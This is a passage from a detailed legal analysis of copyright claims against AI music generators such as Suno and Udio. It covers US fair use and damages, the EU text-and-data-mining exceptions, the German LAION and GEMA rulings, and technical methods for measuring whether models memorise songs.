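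Nash was speaking about one very large company, though, and executives have good reason to reassure investors. Chhabria suspected that dilution would hurt unknown authors more than famous ones, since readers look for famous authors by name. If the same is true in music, the major labels would have difficulty proving that harm, because their catalogues are full of famous artists. The independent musicians suing Suno may have better evidence. Section 107 also refers to the "potential market", so today's small share doesn't settle the question, although Nash was confident about the future as well.

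Even solid evidence of dilution might not show that the copying caused it. A generator trained only on licensed songs could also fill a streaming service with new tracks. Suno says it trained version 6 this way, though Campbell reports that Universal and Sony dispute this. If licensed models cause as much dilution, the labels would have to show that the unlicensed recordings made the older models more harmful, perhaps by making those models' songs good enough to compete.

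The U.S. Copyright Office acknowledged that dilution is "uncharted territory" but thought the statute's wording was broad enough to cover it. Alsup disagreed with that reading. The underlying dispute is whether copyright should protect musicians from works that don't copy theirs, which can't be settled by a market study or an earlier case about a single competing product.

### Imitation under section 114(b)

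Copyright gives sound recordings less protection against imitation than it gives books and compositions. Under section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, the owner of a recording can't stop someone from making an "independent fixation of other sounds", even if those sounds imitate the original. A wedding band that has permission to use the song "Take It Easy" can record it with the same guitar tone, harmonies and tempo as the Eagles without permission from the owner of the 1972 recording.

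Suno argues that its generator also makes new sounds rather than sampling old ones, so a song that merely resembles a recording doesn't infringe the label's copyright. This argument extends to training because, under *Sega*, hidden copies may be fair use when a developer needs them to make a lawful product.

The section may also affect the argument over dilution. Congress decided that labels must tolerate sound-alikes, even ones that cost them sales. If the law permits an imitation, it is strange to count competition from it against Suno.

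The labels can reply that section 114(b) covers the new recording, not the files copied to make it. A wedding band can learn a song by listening to the radio, but Suno downloaded permanent copies. A band also needs rehearsals and studio time, which limit how many imitations it can make. When Congress wrote the rule in the 1970s, it was thinking of people playing instruments and had no reason to consider a service that generates songs in seconds.

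The labels have the better reading of the section's text, which doesn't mention copies made in the process of imitation, but Suno has the better argument about the section's purpose, at least for songs that are only similar in style. Congress chose to let anyone imitate music, and Saylor may hesitate to let the labels use the market harm factor to prevent it.

Section 114(b) doesn't help Suno against the owners of compositions, because it limits only the rights in recordings. Even a wedding band needs a licence for the song it plays.

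### Whether the download defeats fair use

If the labels prove that Suno obtained its files unlawfully, its fair use defence might fail. Alsup came closest to saying that unlawful acquisition defeats the defence. He doubted that a company could ever justify taking pirated copies of books it could have bought, even if it used them for training and deleted them immediately. But the case before him involved a central library that Anthropic had kept for general purposes, which included books it might never use in training.

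Chhabria treated downloading and training as parts of one use. Meta had downloaded the books to train its models, so he judged the downloads in light of that purpose. The source could still matter, for instance if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites survive, but it wasn't decisive.

The U.S. Copyright Office also took a middle position, saying that knowingly training on pirated or illegally accessed works should weigh against fair use but not settle the matter.

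Older Supreme Court cases don't resolve the disagreement. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1985), the Court counted a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs against the magazine. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court doubted that bad faith has any role in fair use.

YouTube also differs from a pirate library, which has no right to distribute its books, because the labels put much of their music on YouTube themselves. Suno took permanent files from a source that was allowed to stream the music. Alsup's argument that the company could have bought lawful copies still applies, since shops sell most popular recordings as downloads or CDs.

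Calling the download "unlawful" can also be circular. If the labels mean only that Suno copied without permission, they are assuming that the copying wasn't fair use, which is what the court has to decide. Section 1201 may give them the independent reason they need. If Suno bypassed an access control, it illegally accessed the recordings in the sense the Copyright Office had in mind. Suno could then owe separate damages for the circumvention, which could also count against fair use.

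Based on the legal authorities so far, an unlawful download is unlikely to defeat fair use automatically. A judge would more probably count it against Suno in the fair use analysis and treat any violation of section 1201 as a separate issue. Alsup's approach would be much worse for Suno if the labels could show that Suno had kept recordings for purposes other than training.

### The lawsuits against Suno and Udio

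Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in Massachusetts in June 2024 over 560 recordings, which they say are only examples. Warner later settled and left the case.

In August 2026, Saylor refused to let the labels add another 61,026 recordings to the case, saying that so many works would complicate and delay it. He said a ruling on fair use would "likely resolve the predominant issue" and that Suno was entitled to a timely one. He also said the labels were entitled to pursue any valid claims, and suggested they file a separate suit. Universal and Sony did so on 18 September over 60,202 recordings, with separate claims for those made before and after 1972, when federal copyright began to cover new sound recordings.

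Suno raised fair use and several other defences against the new suit. It accuses the labels of misusing copyright to extend a monopoly over music, and it says any infringement was innocent. On 30 October it asked Saylor to pause the suit until he decides fair use in the 2024 case, as PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026) reports. The request is sensible, since both suits concern the same downloads and training, and Saylor had already mentioned the possibility of a pause. He has apparently not ruled on the request yet.

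That same day, Saylor set new deadlines for the 2024 case: 20 November 2026 for the end of fact discovery on the circumvention claim, 28 January 2027 for initial expert reports, and 22 June 2027 for dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide issues without a trial.

The deadline for those motions was once 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, and later 8 January 2027. It was postponed again after both sides asked for more time because of the new suit, so the extra recordings delayed the 2024 case even though they were kept out of it. Even if Saylor rules promptly, a decision on fair use seems unlikely before the second half of 2027, and the loser will probably appeal.

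Sony is the only major label still suing Udio. It filed another suit in New York in July 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*). The new suit covers thousands of recordings and came after a judge refused to expand the original case, much as happened with Suno (Law360, *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*).

Music publishers have opened another front. Reservoir's October suit against Suno, in California, concerns 1,050 compositions and includes claims for infringement, circumvention and removing copyright information. Press reports put the damages claimed at about $186 million, PayAuthors says. That matches the legal maximum almost exactly, assuming one violation of each kind per song:

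- $150,000 per song for wilful infringement comes to $157.5 million.
- $25,000 per song for removing copyright information comes to $26.25 million.
- $2,500 per song for circumvention comes to about $2.6 million.

Owners of rights to music by Elvis Presley and Eminem sued Suno in November (Chen, 2026, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*). The website ChatGPT Is Eating the World counts nine music cases against Suno: five before one judge in northern California, three before Judge Saylor and one in Illinois. The California judge could rule on fair use before Saylor does, although most of the California cases are much newer.

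A fair use ruling on lyrics may come sooner. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO have asked a California judge to rule that Anthropic infringed copyright in the lyrics to 499 songs, by training Claude on them and by reproducing them in Claude's answers (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Anthropic replies that it trained on the lyrics along with billions of other works, and that users are responsible for any lyrics Claude produces (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)).

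Judge Eumi Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence on 21 October, saying that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later, Lee called the company's arguments "slippery" and complained about not getting clear answers on the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). A win for Anthropic would be of limited help to Suno, because Claude is a general-purpose model and the case doesn't involve sound recordings.

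In GEMA's case against Suno, a Munich court found against the company under US as well as German copyright law, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. The court evidently didn't think fair use excused the copying it ruled on. American judges may read its reasoning, but they don't have to follow it.

### What Suno could owe

Statutory damages for infringement normally range from $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Circumvention costs $200 to $2,500 per act. For the 60,202 recordings in the labels' 2026 suit, the totals are:

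| Award | Amount for each recording | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Infringement, ordinary minimum | $750 | $45.2 million |
| Infringement, maximum if not wilful | $30,000 | $1.81 billion |
| Infringement, maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $9.03 billion |
| Circumvention, minimum | $200 | $12.0 million |
| Circumvention, maximum | $2,500 | $150.5 million |

A fair use win would eliminate damages for infringement, but perhaps not for circumvention. The maximum infringement damages for the 560 recordings in the 2024 case are $84 million.

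These totals assume that Suno copied every recording on the list, that the labels own all of them, and that the labels met the registration or filing rules in time. The circumvention totals also assume that every file came from YouTube and that each download was one act. Downloading a song twice might count as two acts, and this claim would not cover recordings from other sites.

The infringement totals also depend on what counts as a "work". The statute treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, and the Second Circuit has applied this to albums. If ten recordings on the list came from each album, the 60,202 recordings would count as about 6,000 works, and the maximum would fall to roughly $900 million. Saylor's circuit instead asks whether each part has independent economic value. This test favours the labels, because people buy and stream songs individually.

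The amount within the range depends heavily on the judge or jury. At Anthropic's settlement rate of about $3,000 a work, 60,202 recordings would cost Suno around $180 million, less than half of what it raised in June 2026. A jury could award far more. In *Sony v. Cox*, a case about internet customers who shared music illegally, jurors awarded the record companies $1 billion for just over 10,000 works, or nearly $100,000 each. That award was overturned on appeal, but at the same rate Suno would owe about $6 billion, more than its valuation in June.

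## What European text-and-data-mining exceptions allow

European Union law has no general defence like fair use, so a developer who copies music without permission needs a specific statutory exception. Two exceptions matter for music generators. Both come from a 2019 copyright directive, which member states had to write into their national laws, and both allow copying for text and data mining. The directive defines text and data mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data "in order to generate information", such as patterns, trends and correlations.

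The exceptions cover both recordings and compositions, so a developer who meets the conditions needs no licence from the label or the publisher to make the copies.

### Articles 3 and 4

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose |
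| Access | Works to which they have lawful access | Lawfully accessible works |
| How long they may keep copies | As long as research requires, including for checking results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
| Can owners opt out? | No | Yes, by expressly reserving their rights in an appropriate manner |

The directive also makes contract terms unenforceable if they conflict with Article 3. It has no such rule for Article 4, so a streaming service's ban on downloading may bind a company where it couldn't bind a university.

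Neither article lets anyone share the copies. A laboratory that downloads 50,000 songs for mining may train on them but may not publish them. However, German law lets non-commercial researchers share copies with a limited group for joint research and with people checking the quality of their work.

Article 4's time limit on keeping copies is vague. A company that trains one model and stops should delete them, but one that trains a new version every six months could argue that its mining never ends.

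### Whether training counts as mining

Legislators agreed on the directive before today's generators existed, and lawyers have since argued about whether it covers them. The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice involves a news story about a Hungarian singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google's Gemini chatbot summarised the story for a user and mentioned a pool that was not in the article, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. The news site's operator, Like Company, sued Google, and a Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

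On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to reject both training questions as hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Like Company also relied on press publishers' special right over the "online use" of their publications, and Szpunar didn't consider training an online use.

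He answered the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. In his view, training involves reproducing protected works, so a developer needs permission or an exception. He said the mining exception generally covers this copying.

The CJEU's press release on the case, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), notes that an advocate general's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not ruled by early December 2026. If they agree with Szpunar that the training questions are inadmissible, the judgment will probably leave those questions open, and national courts will have only his reasoning as guidance. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had already called the link between training and the facts of the case "spurious at best".

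Some scholars think a developer may not need an exception for training. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a Google-funded study, Bonadio (2026) argues that training isn't reproduction because it encodes statistical patterns. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may be reproduction. This disagreement matters less for music generators trained on downloads, since saving a song from YouTube makes a copy before training starts.

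One argument against applying the exceptions to generative AI is that legislators couldn't have fully anticipated it when they wrote them. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of independent scholars, makes this argument. It accepts that the exceptions can cover some training operations, but not every stage from assembling a dataset to generating an output.

Later laws weaken the argument about what legislators foresaw. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 never applied to them. Italy's 2025 AI law expressly includes mining "through artificial intelligence models and systems, including generative AI" in the exceptions, as long as access was lawful, according to the consumer group Euroconsumers (2026). A Budapest appeals court has also treated large-scale scraping and indexing of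 websites as mining under Article 4 (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025).

Another argument is that generative training falls outside the definition of mining. In a 2024 study for the German authors' group Initiative Urheberrecht, the legal scholar Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober argued that mining extracts information from works, whereas generative training also exploits how the works express it. For example, a musicologist who measures the tempo of 10,000 songs gets a table of numbers, while Suno's training produces a system that makes songs. However, the definition expressly includes patterns, which a music generator learns in enormous numbers, and it does not limit the miner to using them in a report.

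Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case* reports that Like Company told the Court the exception shouldn't cover training that harms publishers economically and serves no research purpose. The research argument is weak because only Article 3 requires a research purpose. Economic harm matters under the three-step test, which allows an exception to apply only in special cases, and only if it doesn't conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests.

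Szpunar concluded that the test doesn't change his reading of the exception. But he was discussing language models, and a court might see more conflict when a company trains on songs and then sells songs, especially now that labels license their catalogues for this purpose. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, which defends the use of the mining exceptions for AI, accepts that the test calls for a case-by-case assessment. So even if a court ruled that a chatbot passes the test, there would still be room to argue over whether Suno does.

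One answer to the labels is that the opt-out protects their licensing business, since an owner who wants to be paid can reserve its rights and sell a licence. But this works only if the owner has some bargaining power. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 premises about markets in Szpunar's opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, and Schrepel says no competition authority has found this to be true. It is plausible for Universal but much less so for a songwriter with 300 monthly listeners.

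Excluding training from the exceptions has drawbacks too. In the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, the Society warns that a rash decision could push Europe toward a "licensing economy", in which non-European multinationals offer AI as a service while creators' consent and the distribution of revenue remain unresolved. Such a rule would cause little trouble for a company that can afford Warner's catalogue, but it would probably hinder a university group unless the group could still use Article 3.

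### Lawful access and technical barriers

Even if training counts as mining, both articles require lawful access. According to the directive's preamble, this includes access through subscriptions or open-access policies, and access to content that is "freely available online". A song that its label has put on YouTube for anyone to hear seems to meet this condition, at least for listening.

Szpunar sets two limits, according to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), a German summary of the opinion. Developers may not collect from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or bypass technical protections. Downloading the copy of Spotify's catalogue that Anna's Archive announced would breach the first limit, whoever did it and for whatever purpose.

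Unauthorised uploads on YouTube are a harder case, because YouTube isn't a pirate site but some of its users post music they don't have the rights to. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice held that the exception for private copying doesn't cover copies from unlawful sources. A court could extend that rule to a bootleg in a training set. By Szpunar's standard, one bootleg would be unlikely to disqualify the whole collection from the text-and-data-mining exception, since the developer went to a lawful site.

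Some scholars resist making lawful access depend too closely on whether the source is lawful. Szkalej (2025) cites Thomas Margoni's blog post "Saving Research: Lawful Access to Unlawful Sources". People who study piracy or bootleg recordings, for example, can hardly work only with authorised copies.

The limit on bypassing protections matters most for stream ripping. Article 6 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive requires member states to prohibit anyone from circumventing "effective" technological measures when they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are doing so. These measures include copy controls as well as access controls. Suno's main defence to the US circumvention claim, that YouTube's cipher only makes copying harder, would therefore help little in Europe.

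In 2023, a regional court in Hamburg ruled for Universal, Sony and Warner against Uberspace, which hosted YT-DL's website. The court treated YouTube's rolling cipher as an effective technological measure. This was a first-instance ruling about a web host, but the court went further than Judges Saylor and Hellerstein, who have only let claims about the cipher proceed.

The mining exceptions don't give researchers a right to break technical protection measures. Where a measure blocks permitted mining, copyright owners are supposed to provide a way to carry it out, and member states must step in if they don't. This duty also covers on-demand services. In principle, a university could ask for usable files and complain to the responsible national body if it got none. This process is slower and less certain than downloading with yt-dlp, which may be why researchers who describe their downloads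 seldom mention asking for files.

In his advice on chatbot answers, Szpunar similarly thinks a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's rights if it reaches an article by bypassing an effective measure that restricts access to the article or its extraction, the CJEU explains. Including extraction matters for music because YouTube lets everyone hear a song but restricts taking the file. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license their free articles for reuse by chatbots, Rijo reports. Both points concern the press publishers' right, so a court would have to apply them to music by analogy.

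A developer can't rely on the private copying exception either, because it covers individuals who copy for their own non-commercial use. In April 2026, the Court of Justice ruled that offline streaming copies fall outside the exception, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning the private copying exception for offline streaming copies*.

### Kneschke v. LAION

German courts have applied the research exception to an AI dataset. In 2021, LAION, which later published the music link list LAION-DISCO-12M, was building a collection of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued after LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his pictures from a photo agency's website and used software to check whether the picture matched its description.

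The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024, and the Higher Regional Court upheld the result in December 2025. According to Freshfields, the appeals court held that creating a training dataset is itself scientific research because it is a methodical, verifiable procedure aimed at gaining knowledge. The court also considered the later use of the dataset for AI training to be research. LAION counted as a research institution because it pursued no commercial purposes and there was no evidence that a company had decisive influence over it or privileged access to the results.

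On this generous reading, a company that trains on a free public dataset doesn't have privileged access, because everyone else has the same access, even if the company profits most. Critics call it "data laundering" when a non-profit collects material under the research exception and a business then uses the result.

However, LAION's copying was easier to defend than the copying behind most music datasets. Anyone could see the preview in a browser, LAION didn't have to get past a cipher to save it, and the published dataset contained links instead of pictures. A German court could follow the Hamburg reasoning and still rule against researchers who had downloaded songs with yt-dlp. The Higher Regional Court also allowed a further appeal, so a higher German court may still disagree.

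### How an owner reserves its rights

The Hamburg judges also considered Article 4, which lets owners opt out. According to the directive's preamble, an opt-out for works on the internet should be machine-readable, for example in metadata or a website's terms and conditions. The photo agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content, but the prohibition was written in ordinary English.

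The Regional Court was inclined to accept a rights reservation written in ordinary language, reasoning that AI can now understand it. The Higher Regional Court disagreed on the facts, because Kneschke hadn't shown that suitable technology existed in 2021, when LAION made its copy. On that approach, a reservation that was ineffective in 2021 could be effective in 2026, which would favour developers who collected their music early.

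Szpunar similarly thinks terms and conditions can be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret them, KIberblick reports. He also accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended, a setting with which a website can refuse to let Google train on its pages. A robots.txt file could therefore be legally decisive in Paris, even though one did not help Ziff Davis under section 1201 in New York.

All of these methods suit publishers that run their own websites, but people seldom find music that way. Suppose Mirela Voss, the invented singer of "Salt Road", posts a machine-readable "no AI training" notice on a personal website. A program that downloads the song from YouTube Music never visits that website. Voss can't edit YouTube's robots.txt, and a statement embedded in the audio file may be lost when YouTube converts the upload to its own format.

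Large companies have tried to reserve their rights through public declarations. In May 2024, Sony Music published one covering its catalogue and wrote to hundreds of AI companies. Someone at a company can read such a letter, but a crawler can't use it to identify who owns a track on a fan's channel. It remains unsettled whether a general declaration is "appropriate" for music on other companies' platforms, and whether YouTube's own ban on automated downloading counts as a reservation, since YouTube doesn't own most of the music.

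In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) calls for standardised, machine-readable reservations so that everyone knows which ones are valid. Meta paid for this policy brief, which generally defends the opt-out system, but musicians would benefit from clearer rules too. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft plan to honour a common robots.txt signal against AI training, according to KIberblick. Even if Suno and Udio joined them, the signal would apply to a website and not to a song, which can appear on dozens of sites.

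Copyright owners who opt out of text and data mining also need to find out whether developers complied. Szpunar refers them to the training-data summaries that the EU AI Act requires from developers of large models.

### Copying outside the European Union

Copyright is territorial, so whether a copy is legal usually depends on the law of the place where someone makes it. If Suno downloaded its recordings in the United States, Article 4 may not apply to the downloads. Conventus Law reports that in *GEMA v. Suno*, the Munich court applied US law to the training in the United States.

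If the place of training determines which law applies, a company could avoid European opt-outs by training elsewhere and selling the finished model in Europe. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* argues that the EU AI Act closes this gap for general-purpose models by making the place of training irrelevant. At the *Like Company* hearing, Szpunar asked where training had happened and which law applied. *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* (Guadamuz, 2026) calls this line of questioning "particularly problematic". The opinion treats training abroad as hypothetical, so the judges can decide the case without ruling on it.

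### Testing Moûsai's research claim

For Moûsai, Schneider and colleagues chose songs from Spotify playlists and downloaded the audio from YouTube. They wrote that the law grants "an exemption for using copyright infringing copies" when the purpose is scientific research, citing Article 3.

Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations copy works "to which they have lawful access", which is nearly the opposite of licensing them to use infringing copies. The claim that it allows such use cites a reference from 2016, the year the European Commission proposed the directive, but the proposal required lawful access too.

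Perhaps the team meant that an exception makes copying lawful for researchers when it would normally infringe. That claim is more defensible and roughly right, but it leaves out the condition most likely to cause trouble.

The project has a strong case on the other conditions. ETH Zürich and the Max Planck Institute are clearly research institutions, and the model began as part of a master's thesis. The team published its methods, and rights holders couldn't have opted out. The case is weaker on the download. Most of the songs were probably free to hear on YouTube, so the team could lawfully listen to them. But if saving the files meant bypassing the rolling cipher, Szpunar's standard would make the access unlawful, and the team might also have broken the separate ban on circumvention. Schneider and colleagues don't name their download tool in their account of the dataset.

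The answer may also depend on which country the computer was in. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act implements Article 3 and, by referring to the general mining exception, requires lawful access. A Max Planck researcher who downloaded the songs in Tübingen would need lawful access and would be subject to the German ban on circumvention.

Switzerland isn't in the EU, so Article 3 doesn't apply there. Article 24d of the Swiss Copyright Act has allowed copying for scientific research since April 2020, if a technical process makes the copying necessary and the researcher has lawful access to the works. The exception covers commercial research and research outside universities, and copyright owners can't opt out. Unusually, Swiss law also prevents owners from enforcing the ban on circumventing technical protections against someone who bypasses them solely for a use that the law permits.

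A download in Zürich would therefore have been safer than the same download in Tübingen. Even so, it might not have been lawful, because a Swiss court would have to decide whether a free stream gives lawful access to the file. The team's account of the dataset doesn't identify the country where the team made the copies, and it relies only on EU law, which was probably the wrong law for at least some of the work.

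Stability AI, a company that develops generative models, supplied computing resources for the first version of Moûsai. This alone doesn't disqualify the team from the exception. Under the directive's preamble, research organisations can work with private partners and use their technology. A research body loses its status only if a company has decisive influence over it and can get preferential access to its results, and lending computers to a university group falls well short of that. The support would matter more if the team had copied the recordings to Stability's machines, because those would be additional copies, perhaps in another country, and the team would have to show that it was still doing the mining itself.

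The team also published its collection code. As with a link-only dataset, everyone who runs the code makes new copies and needs their own legal basis. A French university could rely on Article 3, with the same doubts about access. A French startup would need Article 4 and would have to leave out every song whose owner had validly opted out. The paper's procedure doesn't check for opt-outs, since researchers don't need to.

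A company that only runs a finished model hasn't made the training copies, so it doesn't need an exception for them. It could still be liable if the weights contain copies of songs or if the model's output reproduces them. Schneider and colleagues seem to treat research use as exempt even when the generated music resembles existing works, but Article 3 covers copying music to analyse it, not publishing a song that comes out too close to the original.

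## Whether the trained model and its songs are copies

Suppose someone asks a music generator for a 1970s disco song about a Russian mystic. Copyright doesn't protect the style, so the model can imitate disco's thumping bass drum and busy strings, but if the result has the tune of Boney M.'s "Rasputin", the model has reproduced a song. Whether the model's weights contain a copy of "Rasputin" is a separate question, since they could contain one that no user ever gets the model to output.

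*Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a study of models that turn lyrics into songs, also distinguishes replicating a song from imitating an artist. According to its survey of earlier work, the evidence that lists of tags can bring out an artist's style is anecdotal. The evidence that models replicate songs is stronger.

### How a model comes to memorise a song

A model memorises a training work when it retains the work so closely that it can reproduce it. Training on a recording once changes the model's weights only slightly, but repeated training on it keeps moving them in the same direction, until the model predicts that recording's own notes and not just notes typical of its genre.

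Hits are likely to appear many times in the training data, because a collection taken from YouTube can include repeats, concert recordings and covers of the same song. Suno told the Munich court that training data can include several variations of a work. This repetition strengthens the links a model learns between the song's metadata, including its lyrics, and features such as its key and rhythm. The effect is greater if the metadata is rare, and a song's complete lyrics are among the rarest metadata.

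Long training has a similar effect, because the model goes through the same collection many times. *SSIMuse* (2025) cites early work in which Music Transformer, a model that writes notes instead of audio, tended to repeat its input pieces late in training. Memorisation in audio diffusion models also grows as the training set shrinks, according to *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026), so a university model trained on a small collection may memorise a larger share of its songs than a commercial one.

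A model may reproduce a memorised passage only when the input is specific enough. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) examined generated stems, the separate instrument parts of a song. The model reproduced one memorised stem in all eight runs when given the same surrounding audio as before, and in none without it. The researchers presume that the model had seen that audio as an input during training. The experiment shows how strongly a prompt can affect the output, but because it involved a single stem, it doesn't show how often models memorise.

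### Measuring memorisation

In an early test in 2023, Agostinelli and colleagues at Google gave their model, MusicLM, up to 10 seconds of a training recording and had it continue for five seconds, always choosing the most likely next token. All 125 coarse tokens it produced matched those of the real recording in fewer than 0.2 percent of cases.

Different sequences of tokens can sound much the same, so the team also counted near matches. It measured the distance between the two sets of tokens in a learned representation of sound and treated them as a match if the distance fell below a threshold. About 1 percent of the examples matched, and 1 percent of MusicLM's five million training clips would be 50,000. But the closest matches were mostly monotonous passages, where a resemblance means little.

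Neither count would reliably catch a familiar tune in a new arrangement. For that, researchers compare melodies. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which presents a model that writes scores, uses

$\text{Sim} = 1 - \text{WER}(A, B)$

where WER is the number of changes needed to turn melody $A$ into melody $B$, divided by the melody's length. If one note in ten differs, WER is 0.1 and the similarity is 0.9. Simple tunes resemble many others, so the method also looks at the second-closest training melody. Distances of 0.05 and 0.60 suggest that the model copied one particular song, while 0.05 and 0.06 suggest a phrase that many songs share.

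Melody comparison usually needs a single line of notes. SSIMuse avoids this limit by adapting a measure of image similarity, and it detects both exact copies and copies stretched in time. Both methods work on notes, so using them on a recording requires transcribing it first.

YuE, an open model that generates whole songs from lyrics, is one of the few major releases whose developers published a memorisation test. In *YuE* (2025), they gave the model 30 seconds of audio and the original lyrics, then used ByteCover2, a model sensitive to shared melodies, to compare 1,200 generated songs with 1,200 training songs. The highest similarity scores were well below those for real cover versions, and the developers concluded that YuE creates original music.

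The developers' test could easily have missed copies, though. Comparing every generated song with every training song gives 1.44 million pairs, and they looked at the top 1 percent, or 14,400. If YuE had copied 50 songs, those pairs would barely show in the overall distribution. *Bob's Confetti* (2025), which the Munich court later cited, found that lyrics could lead YuE to replicate songs after all.

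The same paper also describes how MusicGen, a model from Meta, reproduced exact or nearly exact fragments of recordings when researchers prompted it with training samples. In another experiment it describes, inaudible watermarks that researchers had put into training audio reliably resurfaced in the output. This result matters to record companies because a watermark is part of the recording, not the song. However, the result doesn't show that the model could play back the recording.

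Detectors are unreliable. In Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs, human listeners judged every stem that a detector had flagged, and the researchers scored the detectors against the confirmed cases. A test modeled on MusicLM's found one real case of copying but also flagged 33 unrelated stems. A test taken from MusicGen flagged four stems, all wrongly. The tutorial reports better results from comparing spectrograms, which chart a sound's frequencies over time, than from comparing embeddings.

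The results of all these tests depend on which prompts researchers try. A model that passes when given song openings may fail when given lyrics. The stem audit also counted only memorised stems that at least one search method had flagged, so it gives no estimate of how many every method missed.

Membership inference tests whether a recording was in the training data, for instance by checking whether the model predicts it unusually well. A positive result would show that the developer used the song, not that the model can reproduce it. A related technique, training-data attribution, aims to identify which songs influenced an output. *TrueMuse* (2026) explains that this is hard because a vast number of songs influence the model at once. It fine-tuned 648 models on selected music so that the right answers were known, then used them to test attribution methods. A method that succeeds on these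 models could still fail on one trained on tens of millions of recordings.

### The six songs in GEMA v. Suno

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court I largely ruled in favour of GEMA, the German collecting society, in its case against Suno (LG München I, 2026). GEMA had to prove that Suno's models had memorised six songs, but not how often they memorise music. The case covers versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno and only the compositions, not the sound recordings or lyrics.

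GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "Disco, late 70s" into Suno. They gave no instructions about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They repeated each prompt and submitted the output that most strikingly resembled the original. The judges listened to the originals and Suno's versions in court and compared the scores.

| Song | Prompts | What Suno's version shared | What differed |
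|---|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | Key, tempo, four-part structure and nearly the whole refrain melody | No intro or closing passage |
| "Big in Japan" | 124 | Verse melody almost note for note | Simpler synthesizer riffs |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | Question-and-answer pattern between verse and refrain | Thinner bass riff, keyboard in place of funk guitar |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | Verse melody, with one small change | Beat twice as fast, no closing trumpet solo |
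| "Rasputin" | 8 | Rhythm of the verses and refrain | Refrain melody matches only in part |
| "Mambo No. 5", refrain only | 4 | Melody and two-note bass | Some notes a semitone lower |

The evidence is stronger for "Forever Young" and "Big in Japan", where Suno's versions follow the originals closely, than for "Rasputin". Part of the verse in "Rasputin" resembles a Turkish folk song, and Suno's refrain keeps only some of the original notes. The judges relied on the combination of a folk-like verse and a new refrain in a major key, which both the original and Suno's version have.

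Suno said GEMA had provoked these results with 338 targeted attempts over several months. The judges answered that repeating a prompt doesn't steer the model, since the odds are the same each time. That is true, but repetition gave GEMA more results to choose from. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so the 176 prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" would have produced about 352 versions. Choosing from that many makes a chance resemblance more likely, but probably not one that runs through the whole song in the same key and tempo. GEMA had far fewer versions of "Mambo No. 5" to choose from, because it needed only four prompts.

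Suno also argued that the syllables and stresses of lyrics largely dictate a song's rhythm and melodic outline. The judges replied that a composer can set the same words to completely different tunes. They are clearly right about pitch, since the words of "Forever Young" don't determine which notes a singer sings. They are less clearly right about rhythm, and they relied heavily on matching rhythms for "Rasputin" and "Daddy Cool". Experts could test how far lyrics determine rhythm by giving Suno the lyrics of songs released after its training and counting how often it produced the original rhythm.

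Suno denied that copyright protected the songs. Its own expert had found parts of them original, including the refrain of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", and the judges cited the expert's report against Suno.

### Why the court found copies in the model

Suno admitted training on the six songs. The judges considered the outputs too long, complex and similar to the originals to be accidental, and thought the prompts were too open-ended to explain the music. They concluded that Suno's models had memorised the songs.

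The judges then had to decide whether a memorised song is legally a copy. EU law defines reproduction broadly, covering copies "in any form". Under German law, a physical medium must hold the work in a way that lets people perceive it, with technical aids if necessary. The judges compared Suno's weights with an MP3 file, which also discards detail, and with a type of JPEG that scatters a picture's information across the file. Users need Suno's generator to hear the memorised song, just as they need a player to hear an MP3. Because the models were on servers in Germany, the copies were also located there.

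Suno objected that its weights hold only learned patterns and are too small to store even 1 percent of the training data. The judges called this irrelevant because GEMA had never claimed that the models stored everything. Suno trained on tens of millions of recordings, so a model that stored only a thousandth of them would still contain at least 10,000.

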